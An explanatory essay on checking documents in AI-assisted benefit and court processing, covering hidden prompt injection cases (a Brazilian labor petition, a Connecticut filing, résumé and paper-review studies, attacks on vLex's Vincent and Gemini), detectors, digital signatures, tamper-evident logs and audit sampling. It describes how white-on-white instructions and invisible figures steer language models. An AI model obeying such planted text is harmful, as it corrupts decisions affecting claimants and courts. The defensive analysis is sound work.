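Unusual patterns across many claims can point to gaming, but an official also has to judge each document individually. This means checking separately whether its content is true, whether the named issuer produced it and anyone has changed it since, and whether it contains hidden instructions. Evidence about the issuer and later changes is called provenance. Hidden instructions are text in a submitted document that addresses the AI and tries to steer its output, which security writing calls indirect prompt injection.

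These documents could all turn up in the running claim, where the true wage is $1,450:

| Document | Content true? | From the named issuer and unchanged? | Tries to direct the software? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The employer's pay stub shows $1,450 | Yes | Yes | No |
| The employer's payroll clerk typed $1,045 on the stub by mistake | No | Yes | No |
| The claimant lost the stub and made a new one with the right figures | Yes | No | No |
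| The claimant changed the stub to show $1,045 | No | No | No |
| The claimant's own letter gives her wage as $1,450 and, in invisible type, tells any AI to approve the claim | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The homemade replacement for the lost stub is a forgery, even though the wage on it is correct. The agency may refuse it as evidence but shouldn't conclude that the claimant lied about her income. The stub containing the payroll clerk's mistake would pass every test of authenticity, and the benefit would still be wrong.

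### Why a language model can take orders from a document

A properly written rule engine keeps its instructions in the program and the claimant's data in fields. If the wage field contains a sentence instead of a number, the engine rejects the entry.

A language model has no strict barrier between its instructions and the documents it reads. The agency's software joins its own request, such as "extract the monthly wage", to the text of the document, and the model calculates a likely continuation from the whole sequence. Developers mark which part comes from the agency and train the model on examples to give that part priority, but nothing guarantees that it will. A sentence in a letter that reads "approve this claim" has the same form as the requests developers trained the model to carry out.

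Federico Torrielli and colleagues at the University of Turin call this failure contextual blindness. They hid instructions in 100 real academic papers, had ChatGPT and Gemini review them, and collected 42,000 outputs, according to Search Engine Journal. Instructions to write a positive review worked more than 98% of the time on both systems.

Such text is easy to hide from people because of how software reads files. A PDF usually stores its characters with their color, size and position. In *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, Sagin explains to fellow lawyers in the Brazilian state of Mato Grosso that a person sees the finished page, but most AI systems extract the characters and ignore their appearance. A judge can't see white letters on a white page, but the model receives them as ordinary text. To check for hidden text, Sagin suggests copying all the file's contents and pasting them into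 a plain text editor, where the invisible words appear in black.

### A petition in Parauapebas

A machine operator in Parauapebas, in the Brazilian state of Pará, sued his former employer, a farm, for overtime and other pay. His lawyers' petition contained an instruction, in white type on a white background, for any AI to contest the petition superficially and not challenge the documents, whatever other command it received. In May 2026 the labor court fined the two lawyers 10% of the amount in dispute, or about R$84,250 (roughly US$16,000).

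Brazil's labor courts use an AI tool called Galileu to help judges draft decisions. TNOnline's *Advogadas são multadas por tentativa de manipular IA* reports that, according to the judgment, Galileu issued an alert and blocked suspicious content in a petition. According to a statement from the regional court that developed the tool, translated in AI Incident Database's *Hidden Prompt Injection in Brazilian Labor-Court Petition Reportedly Tried to Manipulate Galileu* (2026), Galileu found the hidden passages while processing the petition, showed the user a prominent alert with the technical details, and excluded the passages from further processing. It did not propose a penalty. Folhapress' *Juiz pune advogadas que usaram comando oculto de IA para manipular decisão* (2026) reports that the judge then examined the text himself and that the court made it visible by changing the font color.

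Sagin credits the discovery to the court's own analysis of the file. The accounts are consistent if the judge was working with Galileu when the alert appeared, as Veja's *Justiça dos EUA cita caso brasileiro sobre tentativa de manipular inteligência artificial* describes. The court that developed Galileu has an interest in a flattering account, but the judgment, which came from a court in a different region, also reports the alert and the block. Neither document indicates how many hidden instructions Galileu misses. White-on-white is also the simplest way to hide text, according to Sagin.

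In Brazilian procedure, to contest a petition means to file a defense against it. Read literally, the sentence was therefore meant for software used by the farm's lawyers. The judge thought it could have led to a weak defense or a distorted draft judgment, depending on who used AI. The employer never filed a defense and the sentence did no concrete harm, but the judge held that the attempt was enough. He did not punish the worker, who won part of his claim. The petition was thus a genuine filing with a partly sound case and a hidden instruction, and an agency that treated all three questions as one would have had trouble handling it.

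The lawyers deny trying to manipulate the judge. In a joint statement reported by Veja, they said the sentence was there to protect their client from possible failures of the AI tool. This is hard to reconcile with the wording, since an order not to challenge one side's documents favors that side whether the tool works well or badly. Some academics gave a similar excuse after hidden instructions were found in their papers in 2025, saying the instructions were traps for reviewers who secretly used AI. Zhicheng Lin, who analyzed 18 of those papers, rejected the excuse because a trap would tell the AI not to review the paper, whereas these instructions told it to give praise.

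It is also hard to establish who hid the text. Centrum.cz's *Advokátky schovaly do soudního spisu tajný příkaz pro soudní AI* reports that Brazil's bar association suspended both lawyers but lifted one suspension at the end of May, because a technical check had not confirmed that this lawyer had worked on the electronic file. A benefit claimant may likewise submit a letter that a relative or adviser wrote, or that came from a website template. An agency that treated hidden text as proof of the claimant's intent would repeat Michigan's mistake with MiDAS.

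Other Brazilian courts have begun to prepare. CIJMG's *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026), a technical note from a research center of the Minas Gerais courts, warns judges about hidden instructions and explains how to identify them and punish their use. In July, Acre's state court adopted the note and a federal court's security protocol through Tribunal de Justiça do Acre's *Adesão à Nota Técnica CIJMG Nº 19/2026* (2026).

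### White space in Connecticut

On July 24, 2026, a man representing himself in a Connecticut lawsuit, *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*, filed a motion with instructions in tiny white text at the top and bottom for any AI model to produce output that agreed with the motion. Connecticut's courts do not use AI to review or decide filings, and the judge denied the motion after reading a printed copy, according to Mondaq's *Connecticut Court Sanctions Litigant For Hidden “Prompt-Injection” Text In Filings*.

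Sources differ on who noticed the hidden text. Koebler (2026), in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, credits someone working for the court, while Bush and Gray (2026), in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, credit the judge. The court's order, which Koebler quotes, doesn't name anyone. According to the order, two filings seemed to have more white space than the plaintiff's others, and "the Court" identified the hidden text on close review. Either way, a person spotted the odd layout without help from a detector. An agency that receives thousands of documents a day can't rely on staff to notice such details.

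The judge ordered the plaintiff to explain himself and warned him about concealed text. The plaintiff hid more messages in later filings, including a greeting and a link to a cartoon clip. He told Koebler that he had been auditing the court to find out whether it used AI. On August 6 the judge took away his right to file electronically, so he now must bring his papers in person. The judge found no American authority on the point and cited the Brazilian ruling. Like the court in Parauapebas, he held that the attempt was wrong whether or not any software read the text.

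Koebler's outlet, 404 Media, also uploaded the motion to ChatGPT and asked it to decide the case. The Insider's *Житель Коннектикута (США) спрятал в судебных документах невидимые инструкции для ИИ* reports that ChatGPT decided against the motion and, when asked about hidden instructions, replied that it had noticed and ignored them. The result is more encouraging than the 98% in the Turin experiment, but it comes from a single run. Nobody reports testing the same motion without the hidden text, so the motion may have been too weak to succeed either way. ChatGPT also gave its explanation only after it was asked, and that explanation may be plausible but inaccurate. An agency would need to run many of its own documents with and without a planted instruction and compare the decisions.

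Even a court with no AI system for filings can have staff who use AI. The Connecticut judge acknowledged that he had used AI-assisted tools to prepare his decision and had checked their work himself, according to National Law Review's *You Can Use AI in Court. You Can’t Secretly Rig It*. A clerk who pastes a filing into a chatbot for a summary exposes the court to any instructions the filing contains. Connecticut has required filers since June 2026 to verify what their own AI tools produce. But the judge pointed out that a rule about unreliable output does not cover someone who manipulates the input, in a passage quoted in an article by the law firm Jones Walker on Mondaq.

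### Hidden facts in résumés

Courts have found only a handful of hidden instructions. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined a larger sample, 196,682 résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ, and flagged 2,030 (about 1%) as containing hidden text meant to influence screening software. The detector first looks for text that a person could not see, for instance text in the same color as the background. A language model then judges whether each passage is an attempt at manipulation or something harmless, such as part of a watermark.

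The 1% is a rough estimate. The researchers checked a sample by hand and estimated that 86% of this detector's flags were right, which would mean that about 1,750 of the 2,030 flagged résumés contained manipulation, or 0.9% of the total. Missed cases would raise that figure. To look for them, the researchers examined 100 résumés that this detector and a second one had both passed, and found no hidden text. They take this as a sign that misses are rare, but finding none in 100 would be unsurprising even if 2% or 3% of the passed résumés contained hidden text. The two detectors both passed 61,151 résumés, and 3% of those would be about 1,830 missed cases, compared with roughly 720 real cases that at least one detector caught.

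In the longer of the two sets of résumés, the rate was 0.6% to 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and was back at 0.67% in the second half of 2025. This trend is less alarming than the noticeable increase over the past one to two years that the paper's abstract describes. Applicants were already hiding keywords in 2019, before screening with language models became common, because older software searched for keywords too.

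In more than 90% of the flagged résumés, the hidden text listed skills, jobs, degrees, or requirements copied from the job advertisement, and contained no command. The researchers did not check these claims against applicants' real careers, so some may have been true. They also did not measure whether the hidden text got anybody an interview.

Zhang and colleagues suggest why applicants prefer facts to commands. Many screening systems sort a résumé into fields such as skills and education before scoring it. A command like "hire me" fits none of those fields and probably disappears, while a hidden list of programming languages goes into the skills field. *ResumeShield* (2026) says the same and cites experiments in which injected self-promotion improved an applicant's ranking when candidates were of similar quality and few of them did it, but the advantage collapsed when many did.

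A filter that looks only for commands will therefore miss most of this hidden text. Zhang and colleagues tried three existing detectors on 10,000 résumés, of which 100 contained hidden text:

| Detector | Caught, of the 100 | Share of its flags that were right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PromptArmor | 7 | 58% |
| PromptGuard | 5 | 46% |
| DataSentinel | 87 | 0.9% |

DataSentinel caught 87 only because it flagged nearly every résumé. The other two mostly look for explicit commands, and missed at least 93 of the 100. The test doesn't measure how much the researchers' own two detectors miss, because the researchers chose the 100 from résumés that both had already flagged.

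The same approach could work on benefit documents. For example, a pay stub could display a wage of $1,450 while its file also contains an invisible wage of $1,045. A filter that only looks for commands would miss the invisible wage. If the extraction software picks up that figure, the monthly benefit rises from $165 to $286.50. An agency with no other filter could go a year without an alert and believe that nobody had tried to manipulate its software.

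### Stopping an instruction, or limiting its effect

Software could catch the invisible wage by turning the page into an image, reading the image with optical character recognition, and comparing the result with the text stored in the file. The image shows only $1,450, as a person would see it, but the stored text also contains $1,045, so the software flags the stub. This works for hidden facts as well as hidden commands because it tests only whether text is visible, not what it means.

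Zhang and colleagues built a version of this comparison with a model that processes both images and text. They compared it with the cheaper detector that they used for the main count:

| | Rules first, then a language model | Full comparison of page and text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of flags that were right | 86% | 93% |
| Time per résumé | 1.35 seconds | 24.8 seconds |
| Cost per résumé | $0.0001 | $0.0134 |
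| Cost for about 200,000 résumés | $20 | $2,680 |

Even $2,680 is a small expense for an agency, but the full comparison sometimes timed out on long documents and sometimes reported visible text as hidden. Using both detectors seems better than using one. The researchers checked 100 résumés that both detectors had flagged, and all of them contained manipulation. Of 100 flagged only by the cheaper detector, 60 contained manipulation.

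An agency could avoid the comparison by discarding the file's stored text and giving the model only what software reads from the image. Invisible text would then never reach the model, but an instruction in ordinary black type still would. Relying on the image would also produce more errors like the misreading of $1,450 as $1,045.

Scanning can find visible instructions, but honest letters to a benefits office are full of requests. "Please ignore my last form, I sent the wrong one" looks a lot like an attempt to override earlier instructions. A flag should lead an official to read the letter, not count against the claimant by itself. Attackers who adapt to the filters can also get past them.

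Galileu combines the filter with human review. It blocks the passage, alerts the user and leaves the decision to a person. The court that developed it supports this combination by citing sources including guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and its US counterpart, CISA. The person needs to look at the original document because the hidden text may already have shaped the model's summary. The Jones Walker article advises organizations to check documents as they enter the system, since a reviewer can't tell from the output whose instructions the model followed.

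It seems safest to assume that some instructions will reach the model anyway, and to keep documents away from any component that can act. In the running example, one model could read the pay stub and return only a wage, a date and an employer's name. A separate rule engine would check that the wage is a number and calculate the benefit. An instruction to approve the claim could not be passed on, because none of the three fields can hold a decision. The protection weakens if the model may also write a free-text note that a second model reads, because the note could contain the instruction. Separation also does not catch a false wage, because a false wage is still a number.

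The remaining defense is to restrict what the model's output can do. In December 2025, researchers at the security company PromptArmor hid text in a document and gave it to Vincent, an AI assistant for lawyers from the company vLex. Vincent's output covered the chat window with a fake login page that would have sent the user's password to the attacker. vLex fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it. The same hidden text could do far less damage in a tool that displays only plain text.

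In another demonstration, from August 2025, researchers put instructions in calendar invitations and got Google's Gemini to open windows and switch on a boiler in a real apartment. Google responded in part by requiring users to confirm sensitive actions. A benefits agency could similarly keep a document-reading model from changing bank details, sending letters or opening other people's files. These limits have to match the likely attack. VA's death-benefit software cannot refuse a claim, which protects survivors from wrongful refusals, but the same limit on a language model would do little against a hidden instruction, because the sender usually wants the claim approved.

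### Checking whether a document is a forgery

An altered pay stub with no invisible text and no commands passes all of these tests. Software has made such forgeries easier to produce. *Contractor may have used AI to falsify payment dispute financial documents* (Robles, 2026) reports that a US contract appeals board reached this conclusion in August. A legal expert told the outlet that the federal government is "fully unprepared" for how bad they expect AI-driven procurement fraud to get.

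The board's "may have" refers to whether AI was used, which matters less to a payment decision than whether the named bank or supplier issued the document and whether the amounts are right. A detector of AI-generated images would not settle either point, because an honest contractor can use AI to lay out a correct invoice and a dishonest one can falsify an invoice without it.

Agencies have three main ways to test a document's origin:

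| Method | What it tests | What it needs | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image forensics | Whether the image shows traces of editing | Only the image | Forgeries without clear traces |
| Confirmation from the issuer | Whether the issuer's records match the document | A reply from the issuer | The issuer's own mistakes, or its collusion with the claimant |
| Digital signature | Whether the holder of a secret key signed exactly this file | An issuer that signs, and the original file | False figures that the issuer signed; stolen keys |

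Image forensics looks for parts of a picture that do not belong together. A camera or scanner leaves a fairly even pattern of noise across the page, and saving the picture compresses it in a regular way. If somebody pastes new digits over a wage, the noise or compression in that patch may differ from the rest, or the digits may sit slightly too high on the line. The file's metadata may also name an editing program.

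All of these signs have innocent explanations. A claimant may have cropped the picture, used a phone app that sharpens text, or blacked out her account number before sending a bank statement. Forgeries are also rare, so most flags are false alarms even with a good detector. But the test is inexpensive to run and needs nobody's cooperation, so an agency can use it to choose which documents to confirm. In the earlier example with 10,000 claims, the agency would contact employers only about the 585 claims the detector flagged. Accurate replies would clear the honest claimants among them, but the ten forgeries the detector missed would still go through.

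As an outside check, the agency can ask the employer whether it issued the pay stub and what it paid. The agency should take the employer's phone number from its own records, because anyone who can forge a stub can also put a false phone number on it. Employers reply slowly, some have closed, and the call reveals to the employer that a worker has applied for benefits. If the employer doesn't reply, the agency learns nothing about the stub. An employer who is helping the claimant cheat will confirm whatever the stub shows. French employers send pay data directly to the benefits system, so no stub is needed, although this data can also contain the employer's mistakes.

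### How a digital signature works

A digital signature lets the agency check a document's origin without a phone call. It starts with a hash, a number that software calculates from the whole content of a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one digit of the wage almost certainly gives a different one. The employer combines the hash with a secret key to produce the signature, which anyone can check with the matching public key.

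Here is the calculation in RSA, one common method, with numbers far too small for real use. The employer's secret key is 7, and its public key is the pair 3 and 33.

1. The hash of the pay stub is 4. The employer raises it to the power of 7, which gives 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16. This is the signature, and the employer sends it with the stub.
2. The agency raises the signature to the power of 3, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4.
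3. The agency calculates the hash of the stub it received. If that is also 4, the signature is valid.

If the claimant changes the wage, the hash of the altered stub might be 9, which does not match the 4 recovered from the signature. She would need the secret key to sign the altered stub. She could find it by trial and error with numbers this small, but real RSA keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, and nobody knows a practical way to work out the secret key from a public key that large.

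A valid signature doesn't prove that the wage is correct. If the payroll clerk typed $1,045 by mistake, the employer's software would sign that figure. The agency also needs a trustworthy register of each employer's public key, since a forger can make a pair of keys and claim they belong to the employer.

A digital signature is tied to the original file, so if a claimant prints her signed pay stub and photographs the printout, the agency can't verify the photo. Small employers may not sign their stubs at all. As long as many honest claimants have only paper or unsigned stubs, a missing signature is weak evidence of forgery. Signatures probably work best for documents from a few large issuers, such as universities, banks and other government offices, which can all adopt the same system.

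### A log that reveals later changes

Signatures protect a document on its way to the agency. The agency then creates its own records, such as a wage that a clerk types in, and someone inside may later want to change them. In a tamper-evident log, each entry stores a hash of the entry before it, which makes such changes detectable.

This example uses a simple hash, which multiplies the hash stored in an entry by 17, adds the figure in the entry and keeps the last three digits. In this version of the example claim, the claimant correctly reports $1,450, but clerk number 27 types $1,045 by mistake. The first entry in the log has a stored hash of 000.

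| Entry | Content | Stored hash of the previous entry | Hash of this entry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The claimant's form states a wage of 1,450 | 000 | 17 × 0 + 1,450 = 1,450, so 450 |
| 2 | The clerk records a wage of 1,045 | 450 | 17 × 450 + 1,045 = 8,695, so 695 |
| 3 | Clerk 27 approves the claim | 695 | 17 × 695 + 27 = 11,842, so 842 |

Months later the agency discovers the overpayment. To hide his mistake, the clerk changes entry 1 so that the form appears to have stated $1,045. The claimant now seems to have understated her wage, and the agency might accuse her of fraud. But the hash of entry 1 is now 045, while entry 2 still stores 450. An auditor who recalculates the hashes finds the mismatch.

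The clerk could replace the 450 in entry 2 with 045, but that changes the hash of entry 2 to 810 (17 × 45 + 1,045 = 1,810). Entry 3 still stores 695, so the mismatch is now between entries 2 and 3. To remove it, he has to recalculate every later entry.

The toy hash has only 1,000 possible values, so many different entries have the same hash. A wage of $2,450 would also give 450, so the clerk could substitute that amount without changing the hash. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, which has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second entry with the same hash.

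A clerk who can edit one entry may not be able to rewrite the whole log, but whoever controls the system can. Storing 810 in entry 3 changes that entry's hash to 797 (17 × 810 + 27 = 13,797) and makes all three entries consistent. An auditor who has only the log will find nothing wrong. If the agency had sent the original final hash, 842, to an outside auditor, the mismatch with 797 would reveal the change. The outside copy also makes changes to the last entry detectable, which the log alone cannot do because no later entry stores that entry's hash.

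The auditor needs only that one number, because it depends on everything before it. An agency could send the latest hash every evening without revealing anything useful about its claimants. Someone could still rewrite that day's entries before the evening, so for a log of payments the agency might need to send the hash every few minutes. The hash can't restore the original figure, so the agency also needs a backup of the log, preferably stored where the people who run the system can't reach it.

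A hash cannot correct a figure that was false when it entered the log. If the claimant had written $1,045 on the form although she earned $1,450, entry 1 would contain $1,045, and every hash and the outside copy would still match. They would also match if nobody had logged a relevant fact, such as a phone call in which she reported her real wage. A log can also attribute an entry to the wrong person if staff share passwords.

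If the employer's report later shows $1,450, the agency should leave the old entries unchanged and add a fourth with the correct wage, the date and the source. The new entry would store 842, as any next entry would. The claimant, the auditor and a court could then see the figure on her form, the figure the clerk typed, and when the agency learned that they differed.

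## What happens after a flag, and how missed errors are found

When the employer's report arrives and shows a wage of $1,450, the software can flag the claim, but the flag doesn't change the payment. Someone with the authority to correct the decision must receive the flag and have the time and evidence to judge it. If the same fault affects many claims, someone must also be able to stop the system. The agency needs other ways to find errors that raise no flag.

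### From a flag to a correction

The forgery detector in the earlier example raised 585 flags on 10,000 claims and caught 90 of the 100 forgeries. If each flag takes half an hour to judge and the office has 100 hours, staff can review 200 flags. If they pick flags at random, those 200 will contain about 31 forgeries. If they recognize 80% of those, they will stop about 25 of the 90 forgeries the detector caught.

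An official at the US tax agency, the IRS, told government auditors that the agency might shelve a model that flags tax returns for audit, because "the program may no longer have staff to conduct the audits," according to FedScoop's *IRS cuts may mean agency’s ‘AI efforts will not succeed,’ GAO says* (2026). Fewer audits would also leave the agency with less data for training later models.

Time pressure also affects how carefully staff judge a case. At a July 2026 hearing that FedScoop covered, Democratic congresswoman Nikki Budzinski said that the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had cut 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025, and that it punished employees for missing production targets while giving them unreliable tools. She is a critic of the administration, but the incentive she describes is plausible, because an examiner with a quota saves time by accepting whatever the software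 suggests.

VA's disability software has functions for checking officials' overrides, but managers and quality teams were not using them and some staff did not know they existed, according to FedScoop's *VA OIG*. As a result, officials got no feedback on whether their overrides were right. The department plans to finish a new dashboard for overrides by December 31, 2026.

Someone who has good evidence of an error may still lack the authority to correct it. In 2020, an analyst correctly reported that VA's automated death-benefit decisions contained incomplete evidence lists, but the officials who controlled the software closed the report.

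### Wrong risk scores in Allegheny County

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided a rare test of whether staff notice a machine's mistakes in real work. Staff at the county's hotline for suspected child abuse or neglect decide whether to "screen in" each call, which means sending someone to investigate. Since August 2016, software has shown them a risk score from 1 to 20. It estimates each child's risk of being removed from home and of being the subject of another call, and displays the highest score for any child in the case. If any child's removal score is 18 or more, the software marks the call as a mandatory screen-in, which staff can turn down only with a supervisor's approval.

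The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zero, so the software had calculated some scores from incorrect data. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen. They used data on 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding calls that the law required staff to investigate. Most displayed scores were right or nearly right. Some differences arose because information about a family had changed since the call, not because of the fault.

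| Calls | Share that staff screened in |
| --- | --- |
| All calls, both before and after the tool arrived | About 45% |
| All calls marked mandatory | 66% |
| Calls wrongly marked mandatory | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, correct score the same or lower | About 30% |

Staff were less likely to follow a mandatory label when it was wrong. The real difference is more than nine points, because the 66% includes the wrongly marked calls. Still, staff sent an investigator to more than half of the wrongly marked families. Some of those visits were probably justified, since a corrected score below the cut-off doesn't mean a child is safe.

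Staff were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among screened-in calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the agency later provided services in more than half of the cases with an underestimated score, compared with 15% of the others. The decision to provide services is stronger evidence than the corrected score alone, because a social worker makes it after visiting the family. Outside the highest scores, staff responded less clearly to scores that were too high.

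When the correct score would have made screening in a call mandatory, staff screened it in about equally often whatever score they saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. They may have spotted the mistake or mostly decided without the score. But they screened in 58% of such calls before the tool was introduced and 71% afterwards, so its introduction seems to have changed something. A comparison group of staff working without a score after August 2016 would have helped to explain this, but the study had none.

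The staff had advantages that many reviewers lack. They had heard or read the details of the call, which the score did not use, and could look up the family's history in a data system that still held the correct values. They had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. In the running claim, an official could notice the mistake with the pay stub open, but not from the $1,045 wage and $286.50 benefit alone.

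### When staff follow the software and when they ignore it

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to assume nothing is wrong when it gives no alert, despite available evidence to the contrary. Researchers have studied it in pilots, who sometimes rely on automated cues instead of looking for information themselves. According to the research that De-Arteaga and colleagues review, complex tasks and time pressure make it worse, and having to answer for a decision reduces it. The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people ignore a useful tool after seeing it make mistakes.

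Whether a reviewer rejects a mistaken recommendation can depend on the direction of the mistake. A study of Maryland judges, which De-Arteaga and colleagues cite, found that when sentencing recommendations for violent offenses were wrong, judges tended to follow those that were too lenient but discounted those that were too harsh. A benefits official might likewise question a surprising refusal more readily than a surprising grant, or the reverse if managers worry most about overpayments.

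A more recent experiment found little sign of automation bias. Douglas County, Colorado, randomly assigned child-welfare screening teams to work with or without a risk score. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyzed transcripts of 41 meetings in which the teams discussed 207 child-welfare reports. Staff paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When a score differed from their own view, they usually explained the difference away, for instance by saying that the software gave too much weight to a family's past. Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases where a high score led staff to change a decision.

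That habit protects families when a score is faulty, but it also leads officials to ignore correct scores. A flag is most useful when it contradicts what the official already believes. The Colorado staff weren't necessarily wrong to keep to their own judgment, since even a child with the top score of 20 had only a 35% chance of removal from home within two years. The transcripts don't show which of the ignored scores deserved more attention.

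The legal scholar Ben Green is skeptical of relying on staff to catch errors at all. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and argued that people generally can't do what those policies expect of them. He also argued that human oversight then gives false reassurance and lets agencies and vendors shift blame for a bad system to the person who signed off. He proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that its form of oversight works, and that the public should be able to review the justification and evidence before the agency adopts the system.

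Allegheny County shows that people can sometimes catch a machine's errors. But the result depended on conditions that an agency would have to establish for its own staff, which supports Green's proposal. The agency could do so by planting errors in a small number of test files, much as airport security services insert images of weapons into X-ray scans. If staff catch 12 of 20 planted errors, the agency has a rough estimate of a 60% catch rate, which is better than an assumption like the 80% in the food-aid simulation or the 10% staff error rate in the referral calculation. The test files must look like ordinary work, and the agency must remove them before any payment goes out.

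### Counting missed errors with an audit sample

Reviewing flags can tell an agency how many flags were right, but not how many errors it missed. These two invented agencies use different forgery detectors:

| | Agency A | Agency B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claims | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Flags | 585 | 585 |
| Flags that are right | 90 | 90 |
| Forgeries without a flag | 10 | 510 |
| Share of forgeries caught | 90% | 15% |
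| Unflagged forgeries expected among 300 random claims | 0.3 | 15 |

Staff at both agencies see 585 flags, of which 90 are correct. However carefully they review those flags, they can't tell that agency B's detector misses most forgeries. Fully re-examining a random sample of 300 claims from all 10,000 would almost certainly reveal the difference.

If the auditors find no errors in their sample, the true rate may still be above zero. If a share p of all cases is wrong, the chance of drawing n correct ones in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains reasonably compatible with a clean sample is the one at which this chance is 5%:

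(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If auditors find no errors in 300 cases, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 1% (3 ÷ 300, by the rule of three). If the true rate were 1%, a sample of 300 would contain no errors only 4.9% of the time. A program with a million cases could therefore pass this audit and still have up to about 10,000 wrong decisions. Auditors would need about 3,000 cases without an error to lower the limit to 0.1%.

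The rule works only for a sample with no errors. A single error in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%. The limit also applies to the program as a whole, and the error rate can be much higher in small groups. If 30 of the 300 claims had handwritten pay stubs, finding no errors in those 30 is compatible with an error rate of almost 10% among all such claims.

The calculation also assumes that auditors recognize every error in the cases they draw. If they notice only half of the errors, finding none in a sample of 300 puts the limit at about 2%. An auditor who only rereads the file can't find information missing from it, such as the claimant's unreported second job, however large the sample is.

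Quality control in SNAP, the US food-aid program, looks for missed errors by checking case files against outside sources. Each month, states draw a random sample of households that receive benefits. A reviewer re-examines each file, interviews the household, and confirms facts such as wages with employers or other third parties. Federal reviewers then recheck part of each state's sample. The national payment error rate comes from these reviews, so it includes errors that no software flagged. States also review a separate sample of denied applications and closed cases, because the first sample leaves out people who were wrongly denied benefits or cut off.

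An interview can reveal the second job, particularly if the claimant didn't know she had to report it. But she may hide it again, and an employer who pays cash may deny it, so the measured rate is probably a little too low. States also have a financial reason to prefer a low rate, since it determines their penalties, which is a good argument for the federal recheck.

Full reviews take a lot of staff time, so an agency may want to focus mostly on flagged cases. It should still set aside some time to review random ones. Those reviews can also improve the detector by providing examples of errors it doesn't yet recognize.

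### Drift monitoring and faults from the first day

An audit shows how a system performed during the period its sample covers. An accurate system can later become inaccurate because of drift, which is a change in the incoming cases or in how inputs relate to correct outcomes.

Changes in the incoming cases are fairly easy to monitor. Suppose 60% of pay stubs used to come from large payroll companies, 30% from other printed systems and 10% from employers who write them by hand. The shares are now 45%, 30% and 25%. A common measure, the population stability index, adds up the following for all categories:

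(new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

The payroll companies' stubs contribute −0.15 × ln(0.75) = 0.04, the other printed stubs contribute 0, and the handwritten stubs contribute 0.15 × ln(2.5) = 0.14, for a total of 0.18. By a common rule of thumb, a value above 0.1 should be checked and one above 0.25 is a major shift. A flag like this can have an innocent cause, such as seasonal farm work. But if the software reads handwriting badly, its overall error rate has probably gone up.

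The index would miss a change in the law, such as overtime no longer counting as income, because the pay stubs would look the same. To detect such a change, the agency needs correct answers for recent cases, so it has to audit some every month. If auditors check 100 cases a month and the true error rate is 5%, they will find eight or more errors in about one month in eight by chance. With samples this small, it would take several months to be confident that the rate had risen to 8%.

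Monitoring for change also misses a fault that was there from the first day. VA's automated death-benefit letters left out favorable findings from the start of the period that inspectors reviewed, so a chart of the omissions would have shown no change. If the fault in Allegheny County's tool began at launch, comparing each month with the first would have shown nothing unusual either. De-Arteaga and colleagues found far too many zeros by comparing the values that the software used at the time with the same values recalculated later. An agency could run that comparison every week on a sample of its cases.

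### Appeals as evidence

Appeals can uncover errors that every internal check has missed. Randy Leger Diaz, a former Marine, filed for disability benefits in November 2024, and VA refused him monthly compensation for most of his conditions. His lawyer asked for a higher-level review, in which a more senior reviewer re-examines the case. KSL reports that VA then told him it had made errors in collecting his medical evidence, and that he eventually received compensation for some of the conditions. Reviewers at this stage can't consider new evidence, but they can check the file against the law and notice that VA never ordered a required examination.

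One successful appeal can expose a fault that affects thousands of people, if the agency looks for what caused the error and checks similar cases. But the number of successful appeals is a poor measure of how many errors an agency makes. Suppose it makes 1,000 wrong decisions, underpaying 500 people and overpaying 500. If 10% of the underpaid people appeal and win, and none of the overpaid people appeal, the agency records 50 errors and may conclude that it never overpays. If free legal advice then raises the share of underpaid people who appeal and win to 20%, recorded errors double to 100 even though the decisions have not changed.

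Overpaid claimants have little reason to complain or ask for a higher-level review, so someone else has to find those errors. *Errors in disability cases for ‘painful scars’ resulted in overpayment* (Barrett, 2026) reports that a watchdog's review found at least one error in 17,900 veterans' disability cases from June 2024 through May 2025.

Underpaid people often don't appeal either. They may not understand the letter, may not know what they were due, or may never have received a notice, as happened to some people accused of fraud by Michigan's unemployment agency. People with lawyers are probably overrepresented among those who do appeal, so a fault that mostly affects people without help can go unnoticed for longer.

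### The dispute over VA's Automated Decision Support

VA and its critics disagree about whether VA's Automated Decision Support tool has caused a surge in errors, and both sides draw their figures largely from appeals. VA introduced the tool in December 2021 for certain medical conditions. It collects a veteran's medical records, scans them for keywords and data points, and writes a summary. If it finds too little evidence, it orders a medical examination. Otherwise it passes the file to a human rater, who refers to the summary when deciding the claim. The tool handled nearly 300,000 claims in 2023, and by April 2026 it was handling up to 50,000 a month. VA plans to use it on 90% of claims by the end of 2027.

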